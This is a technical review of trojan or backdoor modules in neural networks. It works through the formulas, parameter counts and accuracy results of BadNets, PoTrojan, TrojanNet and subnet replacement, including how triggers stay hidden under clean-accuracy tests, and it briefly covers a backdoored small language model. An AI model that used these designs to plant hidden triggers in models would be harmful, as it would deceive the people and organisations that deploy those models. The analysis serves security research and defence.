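# Small trojan modules in neural networks: unchanged clean accuracy and the size of a trigger detector

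## What a trojan module is and how its cost is measured

A trojan module is a very small neural network, or just a few artificial neurons, that someone adds to a larger trained network (the host model) or uses to overwrite part of it. The module responds to one chosen input pattern, the trigger. If an input contains the trigger, the host model produces an output that the module's author chose in advance. Otherwise, its output stays as close as the author can manage to what it would have been without the module. Security researchers took the word "trojan" from older threats, such as programs with a hidden malicious function and chips with a few malicious transistors, and many of them use "backdoor" to mean the same thing.

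Training a large neural network can take weeks on many processors, so firms often download a finished one or pay someone else to train it, and then test it on ordinary inputs. This raises concern about trojans because such a test can miss hidden behaviour, as *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed. The paper's street-sign recogniser mistook most stop signs with a yellow square sticker for speed-limit signs, but was almost as accurate as a clean recogniser on signs without the sticker.

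### Networks, parameters and output probabilities

A neural network computes its output in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a number (a weight), adds the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. For a whole layer, this is

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_i is the list of outputs of layer i, w_i holds the layer's weights, b_i its biases, and φ is the non-linear function. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and training is the process that sets them so that the outputs match known answers.

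A classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs (one per pixel), 300 neurons in the middle and 10 at the output has 784 × 300 + 300 × 10 = 238,200 weights. Each of the 310 neurons also has a bias, so the network has 238,510 parameters in total. Networks that classify photographs commonly have millions.

Most image networks in this field are convolutional. Each neuron in such a network takes input from only a small patch of the layer before it, and a grid of neurons, called a channel, shares one set of weights, called a filter. The first layer of the digit recogniser that Gu and colleagues used has 16 channels, each with a 5 × 5 filter, and so only 400 weights. One channel from each layer forms a narrow path through the network that can hold a trojan module.

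The last layer of a classifier produces a score z_k for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities can therefore change considerably while the answer stays the same.

### The trigger detector and the payload

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, write a network with a trojan in it as a single formula:

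y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)), with h(x) between 0 and 1

Here x is the input, f(x) is the list of probabilities that the host model produces, and g(x) is the list that the attacker wants. The trigger detector h should output 1 if x carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The payload is the part that changes the output once the detector fires. In the formula, it consists of g and the weighting that lets g replace f.

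A traffic-sign classifier might have three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. For a photograph of a stop sign, the host outputs f(x) = (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). Without a trigger, h(x) = 0, so the first term is zero and y equals the host's output. If someone puts the trigger on the sign, the detector outputs 1, the payload supplies g(x) = (0, 1, 0), and y is (0, 1, 0), which classifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with probability 1. The host still computes f(x), but the factor 1 − h(x) multiplies it by zero.

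Real detectors do not always output exactly 0 or 1, and a small nonzero output on an image without a trigger can change the answer when the host is uncertain. Suppose that h(x) is 0.1 for a stop sign with no trigger on it. The output becomes (0.855, 0.127, 0.018), and the answer is still "stop". For a blurred stop sign on which the host gives (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), the same h(x) makes the output (0.45, 0.505, 0.045), and the answer changes to "speed limit".

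Under the formula, a trojan module can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs only if h is above zero on an input without the trigger or f itself has changed. If h is exactly zero on an ordinary input and the host is unchanged, y equals f, so the network loses no accuracy on that input.

### Poisoning, appending and overwriting

The most common way to install hidden behaviour is through the training data. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave them the label they wanted and trained the network on the mixture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this as the first backdoor poisoning attack. This method leaves the architecture (the layers and how they connect) as the customer specified it, but every weight may differ from what clean training would have produced.

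A detector seems to form in this method even though nobody designs one. Tang and colleagues remark that a poisoned network learns g and h implicitly, and the street-sign experiments support this. In the last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. They had also considered a more direct design, in outline a trojan module, in which a separate network recognises the trigger and a merging layer lets it override the classifier. They set it aside because in their scenario the customer fixes the architecture.

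*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden function in a neural network, a malicious payload encoded in the weights in 2013. In *Neural Trojans* (2017), Liu, Xie and Srivastava trained digit classifiers to give a chosen answer for a "4" in a printed font instead of handwriting. The trojan worked on 99.2% of such inputs. Accuracy on handwritten digits averaged 97.77%, against 97.97% for a clean network, or about 20 fewer correct images in a test set of 10,000. They put the trojan into the existing weights and added no neurons, but noted that a trojan could also be built into a network's topology.

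Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *PoTrojan*, added one or three neurons to trained networks without changing the existing parameters. Their smallest example is a network that converts four binary digits into a decimal number. One extra neuron adds up the four digits and fires only if the sum is 4, which happens only for the input 1111. It then subtracts 1 from the output, so the network outputs 14 instead of 15. They also placed such trojans at every layer of two large image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16. Each of five chosen photographs set off its own trojan every time, and none of 1,000 other photographs set off any. (With 1,000 trials, the true rate of false triggers could still be up to about 0.3%.) A serious limit of the design was that each trojan responded to one particular photograph, not to a pattern that could be placed on any image. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey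 of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, add that extra neurons change the model's structure, which makes them easier to spot.

Tang and colleagues' TrojanNet applies the same idea with a more capable detector. It places a small, separately trained network beside an intact classifier and merges the two outputs. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), calls it the first attack that modifies a model's structure, but Zou and colleagues had added neurons to a model two years earlier.

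Subnet replacement, described in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021), overwrites a narrow path through the host network with a trigger detector. The numbers of layers and neurons stay the same, but the host loses whatever that path contributed. This slightly changes the f in the formula, so accuracy on ordinary inputs may fall even if the detector never misfires. An appended module leaves f exactly as it was, but anyone who compares the structure with the original can see the extra parts.

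### Four measures

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs (those without the trigger) that a model classifies correctly. The clean accuracy drop is clean accuracy before the change minus clean accuracy after it, in percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the output the attacker chose. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that set off the trigger detector.

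Suppose an attacker adds a trojan module to a traffic-sign classifier to make it output "speed limit" when a trigger is present. The attacker tests the classifier on 10,000 ordinary photographs and on 1,000 photographs with the trigger, none of which shows a speed-limit sign.

| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before | 9,700 of 10,000 | 97.0% |
| Clean accuracy after | 9,690 of 10,000 | 96.9% |
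| Clean accuracy drop | 10 fewer correct | 0.1 points |
| Attack success rate | 985 of 1,000 | 98.5% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 10,000 | 0.12% |

The detector misfired on twelve photographs, but the network lost only ten correct answers. The host already got one of the other two wrong, and the answer stayed wrong. The last photograph showed a speed-limit sign, so the forced answer happened to be right. The drop in accuracy can therefore understate how often a detector misfires.

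Definitions of the attack success rate differ. The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) and the survey by Li and colleagues define it over all triggered samples. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) counts only triggered inputs whose true class is not the target, and also reports the rate for the unaltered model. Both precautions are sensible, because correct answers can otherwise be mistaken for successful attacks. If the target were the speed-limit class and a tenth of the triggered photographs showed speed-limit signs, an unaltered model would score close to 10% by classifying those signs correctly.

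Wang and colleagues also report a "target-class false positive rate", which differs from the rate in the table. It is the share of untriggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, so it includes the host's own mistakes. In a small language model that sorted news articles, the figure was 1.45% before any weights were changed and 1.55% afterwards, and only the increase can be due to the trojan. They did not measure how often a detector fired, and where the trojan consists of edits scattered through existing weights, there may be no separate detector to measure.

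Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy is enough on its own. A classifier that answers "speed limit" to everything has an attack success rate of 100% but low clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is an average, so gains in one class can offset losses in another. For the yellow sticker, Gu and colleagues reported average clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for the clean network. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, the average was 90.2%, above that of the clean network, so some of these differences are probably just the variation that any retraining brings.

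### Two inferences from small modules

A trojan module can reduce clean accuracy even when a paper reports no drop. An appended module leaves accuracy unchanged if its detector outputs exactly zero on every ordinary input, but a test set contains only a sample of those inputs. Replacing a subnet changes the host network, and the drop depends on how much the replaced path contributed to the network's accuracy. In either case, a paper that rounds to one decimal place will report a drop of 0.0 percentage points if four images in 10,000 change from right to wrong.

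Trojan modules are tiny compared with their host networks, but their parameter counts give only an upper bound on how many parameters a network needs to recognise a trigger. If a detector with 1,000 parameters works, one with 100 might work too, because the larger one may have been designed to tell thousands of triggers apart, ignore cluttered backgrounds or recognise a sticker from an angle. Published counts also differ in what they include. Some cover the whole module, including the payload, while Wang and colleagues count every parameter whose value changed. In Zou and colleagues' four-digit example, the detector consists of four weights and one firing value, and the payload is one more weight.

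## TrojanNet: a module added beside an intact model

Tang and colleagues designed TrojanNet as a small network that they could train once and then place beside almost any image classifier. Its input is only a few pixels of the image being classified. Guo (2020) uses the name *TrojanNet* for a different method, which hides a malicious network inside a harmless one.

### From sixteen pixels to one output per trigger

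A TrojanNet trigger is a 4 × 4 square of pixels, each black (0) or white (1), which allows 2^16 = 65,536 patterns. Tang and colleagues used only the 16! / (5! × 11!) = 4,368 patterns with exactly five black pixels. Each of these can stand for a different class, so one module can detect thousands of triggers.

The square must be at a position the attacker fixes in advance, such as the lower right corner. A mask (a grid of zeros and ones as large as the image) selects that region and discards the rest, so the module receives only sixteen numbers. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, these are 16 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.03%.

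The sixteen numbers pass through four hidden layers of eight neurons each. Each output neuron forms a weighted sum of the fourth layer's eight values, adds a bias and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1. Each trigger has its own output neuron, whose value should be close to 1 if the region contains that trigger and close to 0 otherwise.

To fit the module to a host, the attacker chooses one trigger for each target class and deletes the output neurons for all other triggers. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs at most 1,000 of the 4,368 outputs. Deleting outputs does not affect the rest, because each output neuron uses only its own weights and the eight shared numbers. A class without a trigger gets a constant zero.

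Training on triggers alone would not have kept the module's outputs low on ordinary image patches. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained it to output all zeros on black-and-white patterns outside the trigger set and on random patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started with only triggers and raised the share of other patches step by step, which made training converge faster.

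Tang and colleagues write that a smaller network could tell the 4,368 triggers apart, and that they used more neurons because the module also had to ignore ordinary patches. They chose four layers of eight neurons each by experiment.

### How the merge layer combines the two outputs

TrojanNet's last layer, the merge layer, always mixes the outputs of the host and the module in fixed proportions. The host determines the prediction on ordinary images only because the module's outputs are then close to zero. TrojanNet has no switch like the h(x) in the general formula, which turns the host's output off when a trigger is present.

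Let g be the list of module outputs, one per class, and f the host's list of probabilities. The simplest mixture is the weighted sum αg + (1 − α)f, with α between 0.5 and 1. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.7. If the module is silent, this sum is 0.3f, so no class can have a probability above 30%, and anyone who looked at the output would notice. They therefore divided the sum by a constant called the temperature, τ = 0.1, and applied softmax:

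y = softmax((αg + (1 − α)f) / τ) = softmax(7g + 3f)

A silent module changes the probabilities but not the predicted class. If every entry of g is zero, the merged probability of class k is exp(3f_k) divided by a sum that is the same for all classes. The exponential function always increases, so the merged output ranks the classes in the same order as the host.

The traffic-sign classifier from the previous section gives f = (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for a stop sign, where the classes are stop, speed limit and warning. Without a trigger, the module outputs g = (0, 0, 0), the exponents are 2.85, 0.09 and 0.06, and the merged output is (0.89, 0.06, 0.05), which is still "stop". If someone places the trigger for "speed limit" on the image, the module outputs g = (0, 1, 0). The exponents become 2.85, 7.09 and 0.06, and the merged output is (0.014, 0.985, 0.001).

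The trigger would override the host's prediction, however confident, because a host probability is at most 1 and so adds at most 3 to an exponent, while a module output of 1 adds 7.

The temperature spreads the exponents apart by making them ten times larger. Without it, the stop sign with no trigger would get a probability of only about 0.40, against 0.30 for each of the other two classes. The temperature does not change which class ranks first.

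A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the module is never perfectly silent. Suppose that the host prefers class a to class b. The merged output prefers b only if

g_b − g_a > (3/7) × (f_a − f_b)

The host's lead is 0.92 for the clear stop sign, so the module would have to output more than 0.39 for "speed limit" to change the answer. For the blurred stop sign, on which the host gives (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), the module would only have to output more than 0.021. In their tests, Tang and colleagues counted the module as silent if every output was below 0.0001. Outputs that small can change the answer only if the host's lead is less than about 0.00023, which is nearly a tie.

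The factor 3/7 is (1 − α)/α for α = 0.7. With α = 0.9 it would be 1/9, so a much weaker stray output could override the host. With α just above 0.5 it would be almost 1, so the trigger would work against a confident host only if the module's output were also almost 1. Tang and colleagues describe the same trade-off, because a module with less certain outputs needs a larger α, and a larger α causes more false positives.

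The published code differs slightly from the paper. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) rebuilt TrojanNet and seven other attacks on one software platform, *TrojanZoo*, whose documentation lists the differences. The platform's developers discussed them with the first author of the TrojanNet paper. In the original code, for instance, the merge layer adds the two outputs without weights. A silent module still leaves the host's answer unchanged, and stray outputs change it only if they exceed the host's whole lead. However, the attack has a smaller margin, and an output of 0.98 for the attacker's class would not be enough if the host were 99.9% sure of its answer.

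### Counting the parameters

The first hidden layer has 16 × 8 = 128 weights and 8 biases, for a total of 136 parameters. The other three each have 8 × 8 = 64 weights and 8 biases, for a total of 72. All triggers share these four layers, which together have 136 + 3 × 72 = 352 parameters. Each output neuron adds 8 weights and 1 bias.

| Output neurons | Host they would suit | Parameters | Share of VGG16 |
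|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any host, one trigger | 361 | 0.0003% |
| 43 | traffic signs | 739 | 0.0005% |
| 83 | Pubfig faces | 1,099 | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 | ImageNet | 9,352 | 0.007% |
| 1,283 | YouTube faces | 11,899 | 0.009% |
| 4,368 | all triggers | 39,664 | 0.029% |

Tang and colleagues give the size of TrojanNet as 0.01% of VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters that researchers often use for comparison. This fits the version of TrojanNet with 1,000 outputs if they rounded 0.007% up, but the complete module, with 4,368 outputs, is about 0.03% of VGG16.

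TrojanNet's reported size of 32 neurons counts only its four hidden layers. With 1,000 outputs, the module has 1,032 neurons, and the output neurons account for 9,000 of its 9,352 parameters.

The module's size as a percentage of VGG16 depends on the size of both. The traffic-sign classifier in the same paper has between 0.6 and 1.4 million parameters, depending on how its layers treat the edges of the image. A module with 43 outputs has less than a tenth of the parameters of the ImageNet version, but at 0.05% to 0.13% it is a larger share of this classifier than the ImageNet version is of VGG16. The absolute parameter count is therefore more useful for judging how large a trigger detector has to be.

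Nearly all of these parameters belong to the trigger detector. The payload is the merge layer, which has only two constants, α and τ, and the wiring that connects each output to its class.

Some details of the network are uncertain, and a few of them affect the count:

- **Activation function.** In the text, Tang and colleagues write that they used the sigmoid. In their table of the architecture, the hidden layers have ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and only the output layer has the sigmoid. According to the TrojanZoo documentation, the code uses ReLU too. Neither function has any parameters, so the count is the same.
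- **Number of layers.** The same documentation contrasts four fully connected layers in the paper with five in the code. The difference is probably only whether one counts the output layer.
- **An output for "no trigger".** In the code, the module has one more output, which should be high on patches without a trigger. This adds nine parameters, or 39,673 for the complete module. TrojanZoo's own version also applies softmax across all the module's outputs, so that each value depends on all the others. Deleting unused outputs would then change the remaining values slightly, and a module that reproduced them exactly would have to keep all 39,673 parameters.
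- **Other layers.** The paper's table has only fully connected layers. Many small networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer and has two trained numbers per neuron. If the code used it after every hidden layer, the count would rise by 64. That would matter for a module with one trigger (425 instead of 361) but hardly for one with 1,000.

### Silence, clean accuracy and attack success

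Tang and colleagues tested the module before attaching it to a model. It identified all 4,368 triggers correctly. They then gave it random patches from the test images of five tasks. All its outputs stayed below 0.0001 for 99.98% of patches from traffic signs, 99.95% from YouTube faces and from images of recorded speech, 99.88% from Pubfig faces and 99.85% from ImageNet.

The ImageNet figure means that about 15 patches in 10,000 produced at least one output above the limit. Most of these may not have changed an answer, since the limit of 0.0001 is far below the 0.39 needed to change the answer for the clear stop sign. The patches also came from all over the images, whereas an attached module takes its input from one fixed place, and the corner of a photograph often shows plain background.

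Tang and colleagues compared TrojanNet with two attacks that retrain the host, BadNets and TrojanAttack. BadNets is the poisoning method of Gu and colleagues. TrojanAttack comes from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018). It picks a neuron in the host, searches for a pattern that strongly excites it, and then retrains the host so that the pattern leads to the attacker's class. The original version generates its own training data, but Tang and colleagues used part of the real data to save time.

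The table shows the clean accuracy drop in percentage points, followed by the attack success rate.

| Host | Clean accuracy before | BadNets | TrojanAttack | TrojanNet | Classes with a trigger (TrojanNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.0% | 0.3; 97.4% | 0.16; 100% | 0.0; 100% | 43 |
| YouTube Face | 98.2% | 0.6; 97.2% | 0.4; 99.7% | 0.0; 100% | 1,283 |
| Pubfig (faces) | 87.9% | 3.4; 98.4% | 1.4; 99.5% | 0.1; 100% | 83 |
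| ImageNet | 93.7% | not tested | not tested | 0.1; 100% | 1,000 |

BadNets and TrojanAttack each had a trigger for just one class, while TrojanNet had one for every class. Tang and colleagues did not test the two older attacks on ImageNet because retraining such a large host would have taken too long. They estimate that installing one trojan by retraining takes about a tenth of the original training time, which can mean hours or days. Attaching the module takes seconds. They call the method training-free. The host needs no retraining, but they did have to train the module beforehand.

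The 100% success rates follow from TrojanNet's design. The trigger replaces all sixteen pixels that the module receives, so the module produces the same output for every image with that trigger. If that output is close to 1, it outweighs any host probability in the merge layer. One correct response per trigger is therefore enough to guarantee success on all images, as long as nothing alters the trigger's pixels before they reach the module. With BadNets and TrojanAttack, the output depends on both the trigger and the rest of the image, so the attack will fail on some images.

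Tang and colleagues write that accuracy drops by 0% on all four tasks, but their results table lists a drop of 0.1 points for Pubfig and for ImageNet. The README for their code, TrojanNet, also reports a 0.1% drop on the ImageNet validation set. For Pubfig, a separate table lists a 0% drop with one, two, four and eight triggers, so the loss may have appeared only when all 83 outputs were in place. More outputs give a module more ways to misfire, but the number of outputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the YouTube classifier has 1,283 of them and a drop of 0.0.

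GTSRB has about 12,600 test images, so an accuracy drop reported as 0.0 points could still mean a net loss of six correct answers. On the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, a drop of 0.1 points means a net loss of about 50.

The paper's figures for Pubfig are inconsistent. It gives the number of people as 85, 83 and 65 in different places. The only test set it describes has 650 images, which cannot produce the reported accuracy of 87.9%, since 571 correct answers make 87.8% and 572 make 88.0%. Tang and colleagues must have used a different test set for this result or averaged several runs. One image in a set of 650 would count for 0.15 points, so a drop of 0.1 could reflect a single photograph or no change at all.

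The 93.7% accuracy on ImageNet is probably top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. The TrojanNet paper names VGG16 and InceptionV3 as host models for this task, and their first answers are correct for about 71% and 78% of the validation images. Top-5 accuracy is a poor test for misfires. If the module wrongly raises a class to first place, the true class usually moves from first to second and still counts as correct. The classes in fifth and sixth place also often have almost equal probabilities, so very small module outputs could swap them without affecting the first answer. The share of images whose first answer changed could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.1%.

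Pang and colleagues independently measured the module's effect on clean accuracy by attaching it to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy was 95.3%, against 95.4% for the clean model. Seven other attacks, all of which change the host's weights, left accuracy between 95.0% and 95.5%. Two of them scored higher than the clean model, and a difference of 0.1 points in either direction is too small to be meaningful in this comparison. TrojanZoo's version of the module doubles the module's output before merging, so a stray output half as large as would otherwise be needed can override the host.

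These results support the claim that TrojanNet reduces accuracy on the test images little, if at all. They also fit the mechanism, since the module is inactive on nearly all patches. Accuracy fell less with TrojanNet than with retraining in every case where Tang and colleagues tested both, and the difference was largest for Pubfig.

### Many triggers at once

TrojanNet differs most from BadNets when an attacker wants triggers for several classes. Tang and colleagues gave BadNets one, two, four and eight classes with a trigger each:

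| Classes with a trigger | GTSRB: success | GTSRB: drop | Pubfig: success | Pubfig: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 0.3 | 98.4% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.5 | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 67.8% | 1.0 | 76.2% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 52.3% | 2.4 | 57.1% | 5.9 |

TrojanNet had an attack success rate of 100% and a 0% drop in clean accuracy in all eight cases. Each trigger has its own output neuron, so adding a trigger does not affect the others.

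Tang and colleagues suggest that BadNets did worse because of the amount of poisoned data. They used poisoned images equal to 20% of the training set for each class, so with eight classes there were 1.6 poisoned images for every original one. A network trained on that mixture may well get worse at both classifying clean images and responding to triggers. The triggers could be another reason, because the patches for the additional classes were different shades of grey, which may be harder for a network to tell apart than distinct patterns. The figures therefore show only that this recipe does not scale to eight classes. Different triggers or less poisoned data might have produced better results.

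### Dependence on position and exact pixel values

TrojanNet works only if the trigger is in the right place. When Tang and colleagues moved the trigger across Pubfig photographs in a grid, the success rate was high only near the intended position in the lower right corner. BadNets had the same weakness, and its success rate could fall from 98.4% to 0% when the trigger moved.

TrojanNet's trigger usually fails when it moves because the mask passes only a fixed region of the image to the module. If the trigger moves one pixel to the left, that region contains three columns of the trigger and one column of the photograph. This is usually not a trigger, so the module does not respond. On a white background, however, it could be a different trigger. If the column that moved out of the region had no black pixels, the region still contains exactly five, and the model may assign the image to a class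 the attacker did not intend.

One could try to solve this by applying the same small module at every position in the image, which would need no further parameters. But a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 221 × 221 = 48,841 overlapping 4 × 4 patches. On Pubfig, 0.12% of random patches failed the silence test, and at that rate almost 60 patches in every photograph would fail. Only some of them would have outputs high enough to change an answer, but the module would still need to be far more reliable than it is. TrojanNet does well on clean images in large part because it examines only one patch per image.

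Tang and colleagues added a five-layer convolutional network, called Trigger Recognizer, that finds the trigger in the image and passes the pattern to the module. With it, the attack worked over a much larger part of the photograph. They do not state how many parameters it has, and they do not count it in the 32 neurons or the 0.01%. It is almost certainly larger than the shared part of TrojanNet. Even a thin version, with 3 × 3 filters, eight channels in each of the first four layers and one in the last, would have 2,049 parameters, against 361 for a TrojanNet with one trigger. They also do not report clean accuracy with Trigger Recognizer in place, although searching the whole image gives the combined module many more chances to misfire.

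The trigger's pixel values also have to be right. Pang and colleagues made the trigger partly transparent, so that the photograph showed through. At a transparency of 0.8, where 0 is opaque, TrojanNet's success rate was 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. A trigger with no effect would give about the same rates, because a tenth of CIFAR-10 images and a hundredth of CIFAR-100 images belong to any given class. With an opaque trigger on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, the rate was 100%. Latent Backdoor and IMC, two attacks that retrain the host, still reached 100% on CIFAR-10 at the same 0.8 transparency.

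Blurring has a similar effect. When Pang and colleagues shrank the triggered images and enlarged them again, TrojanNet's success rate fell by about 90 percentage points. They attribute this to its fixed trigger pattern. If the trigger were a printed sticker on a real traffic sign, changes in distance, angle and lighting would also alter the sixteen numbers that reach the module. Tang and colleagues did not test this case, since they placed their triggers directly in the image files.

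### An existence proof

TrojanNet shows that a trigger detector can be very small. A module with 361 parameters can recognise one trigger, an exact black-and-white pattern at a known position, and give no response to at least 99.85% of random patches. Tang and colleagues measured that rate with all the outputs in place. A module that keeps only one output cannot have a lower rate, because it has fewer outputs that could exceed the limit.

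The upper bound of 361 parameters for that task is probably loose, because the 352 shared parameters had to support 4,368 triggers. A program could check for a single pattern with sixteen comparisons.

The module's task is also much easier than trigger recognition in the usual sense, because a mask selects the right location before the module runs and the pattern always looks the same. If the trigger's position could vary, the parameter count would have to include the part that finds it, and a varying appearance would require more training and perhaps more neurons. TrojanNet's parameter count therefore can't be used to estimate the size of a detector for a sticker that might be photographed from any angle.

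## Subnet replacement: a detector written over part of the host

Subnet replacement, the method of Qi, Xie and colleagues, overwrites a few of the host's neurons with a trojan module, whereas TrojanNet does not change the host's weights. Overwriting neurons is likely to reduce clean accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends on the host.

### A path trained on its own

The module occupies a narrow path from the input to the last hidden layer, usually one channel in each convolutional layer and one neuron in each hidden fully connected layer. For an image x, the path outputs one number, s(x).

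Qi and colleagues train the path separately, as a tiny network of its own, so that this number is about 0 for ordinary images and about 20 for images with the trigger. If x′ is the image x with the trigger added, they minimise the average of

s(x)² + λ(s(x′) − 20)²

over a small set of ordinary images, which need no labels. The constant λ sets how heavily a missed trigger counts against a response to an ordinary image. A larger λ favours attack success, and a smaller one favours clean accuracy.

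They then write the trained weights over the corresponding weights in the host and set every connection between the path and the other neurons to zero, so that neither can influence the other. At the output layer, they give the path's connection to the attacker's class a weight of 1 and its connections to all other classes a weight of 0. The path is the trigger detector, and the weight of 1 is the payload.

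Because no other neuron feeds into the path, its output depends only on the image and the path's weights. An attacker therefore needs to know the host's architecture but not its weights, and can use the same trained path in any network with that architecture.

The payload adds s(x) to the score of one class before softmax. For the clear stop sign from the earlier examples, the host's probabilities (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) could come from the scores 3.86, 0.41 and 0. A trigger for "speed limit" raises the second score from 0.41 to about 20.4, which raises the probability of that class above 0.9999999.

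Without the trigger, a stray output changes the answer from class a to the attacker's class b only if

s(x) > ln(f_a / f_b)

where f_a and f_b are the probabilities that the host would otherwise give. The stray output would have to exceed about 3.5 for the clear stop sign, but only 0.11 for the blurred one with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. Training keeps s(x) close to zero on average, which does not guarantee a small value on every image.

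### Detector weights and zeroed weights

Most of the weights that the attacker changes do not help detect the trigger. They are easy to count in VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) describe in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The network has thirteen convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. Two of these layers have 64 channels, two have 128, three have 256 and six have 512.

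A one-channel path needs one filter per layer. The first filter covers three colour channels, so it has 27 weights and a bias. Each of the other twelve filters takes input from one channel only and has 9 weights and a bias. The detector therefore has 28 + 12 × 10 = 148 parameters in the convolutional layers. (Some versions of VGG-16 also have batch normalisation, which would raise the count to 174.)

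Isolating the path takes far more weights than the detector itself. If one layer has m channels and the next has n, the path's filter in the second layer must receive no input from the other m − 1 channels, and the other n − 1 filters must receive none from the path. Each connection has nine weights, so the attacker sets 9(m + n − 2) weights to zero. That is 1,134 between two layers of 64 channels and 9,198 between two layers of 512. Over the twelve pairs of neighbouring layers, the total is 70,632, or almost 480 zeroed weights for every parameter of the detector.

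The path also has to continue through one neuron in each of VGG-16's two hidden fully connected layers, which have 4,096 neurons each. For 224 × 224 pixel photographs, the last convolutional channel passes on 7 × 7 = 49 numbers, so the detector gains 50 parameters in the first of these layers (49 weights and a bias) and 2 in the second (one weight and a bias).

| Part of VGG-16 | Detector parameters | Zeroed weights | Zeroed weights as a share of all parameters in that part |
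|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 148 | 70,632 | 0.48% of 14.7 million |
| Whole network (ImageNet version) | 200 | 305,515 | 0.22% of 138 million |

The zeros count towards the damage to the host, but they are the same for every trigger, so they do not count towards the size of a trigger detector.

Qi and colleagues put the size of the module at less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity. The figure comes from an earlier version of the work, *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), where it refers to the path alone. That path had one channel in each of the first seven convolutional layers and two in each of the other six. By the same arithmetic as above, it had 298 parameters in these thirteen layers, or 0.002% of the total, which is well within the stated limit. Isolating the path requires setting 118,728 weights to zero, or 0.8% of the convolutional parameters, so 0.05%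 would understate the share of weights that change by a factor of about sixteen. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes more weights than attacks that search for the most effective ones.

### Clean accuracy on seven hosts

Qi and colleagues tested subnet replacement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using an image patch as the trigger. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten hosts of each architecture from different random starting weights and attacked them all with one path. For ImageNet, they took one published host per architecture and attacked it ten times, each time overwriting a randomly chosen path. The table gives the median of the ten runs.

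| Data | Host | Clean accuracy drop (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.24 | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.64 | 99.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 3.45 | 99.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 9.37 | 99.65% |
| ImageNet, first answer | VGG-16 | 1.28 | 99.92% |
| ImageNet, first answer | ResNet-101 | 5.68 | 100.00% |
| ImageNet, first answer | MobileNet-V2 | 13.56 | 99.91% |

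The trigger worked on at least 99% of images in every run, but the loss of clean accuracy varied widely. VGG-16 lost about 0.24 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, lost 13.56 points on ImageNet. A customer who knew MobileNet-V2's published accuracy would notice that drop immediately.

The earlier version reported similar results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues measured an average drop in clean accuracy of 0.31 points over ten hosts. Excluding images that already belonged to the attacker's class, the attack success rate rose from 0.77% to 96.01%.

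Some hosts lost much more clean accuracy than the median. In the worst run of the later experiments, a ResNet-110 fell from 93.33% to 27.88%, so it misclassified 6,545 more of the 10,000 test images than before. Half of the ResNet-110 hosts lost at least 3.45 points. The smallest loss in any of the later runs was 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000.

On ImageNet, Qi and colleagues also measured top-5 accuracy, which fell by 0.67 percentage points for VGG-16, 2.47 for ResNet-101 and 9.31 for MobileNet-V2. These drops were 43% to 69% as large as the drops in top-1 accuracy.

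Qi and colleagues attribute the ranking to width. A one-channel path takes up 1 of 64 channels in VGG-16's first layers and 1 of 512 in its last. ResNet-110 has only 16 channels in its first third, so the same path removes 6% of them. The narrowest layer of MobileNet-V2 also has 16 channels. But width cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-101, like VGG-16, has 64 channels in its first layer and still lost more than four times as many points.

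Qi and colleagues observed that different paths in the same host contribute very unequally to its accuracy, so the accuracy lost also depends on which path the attacker replaces. The attack is widely applicable because it does not require knowing the host's weights. Without the weights, however, the attacker cannot tell which paths are unimportant, and the size of the loss depends on chance.

### The lost path and the false positives

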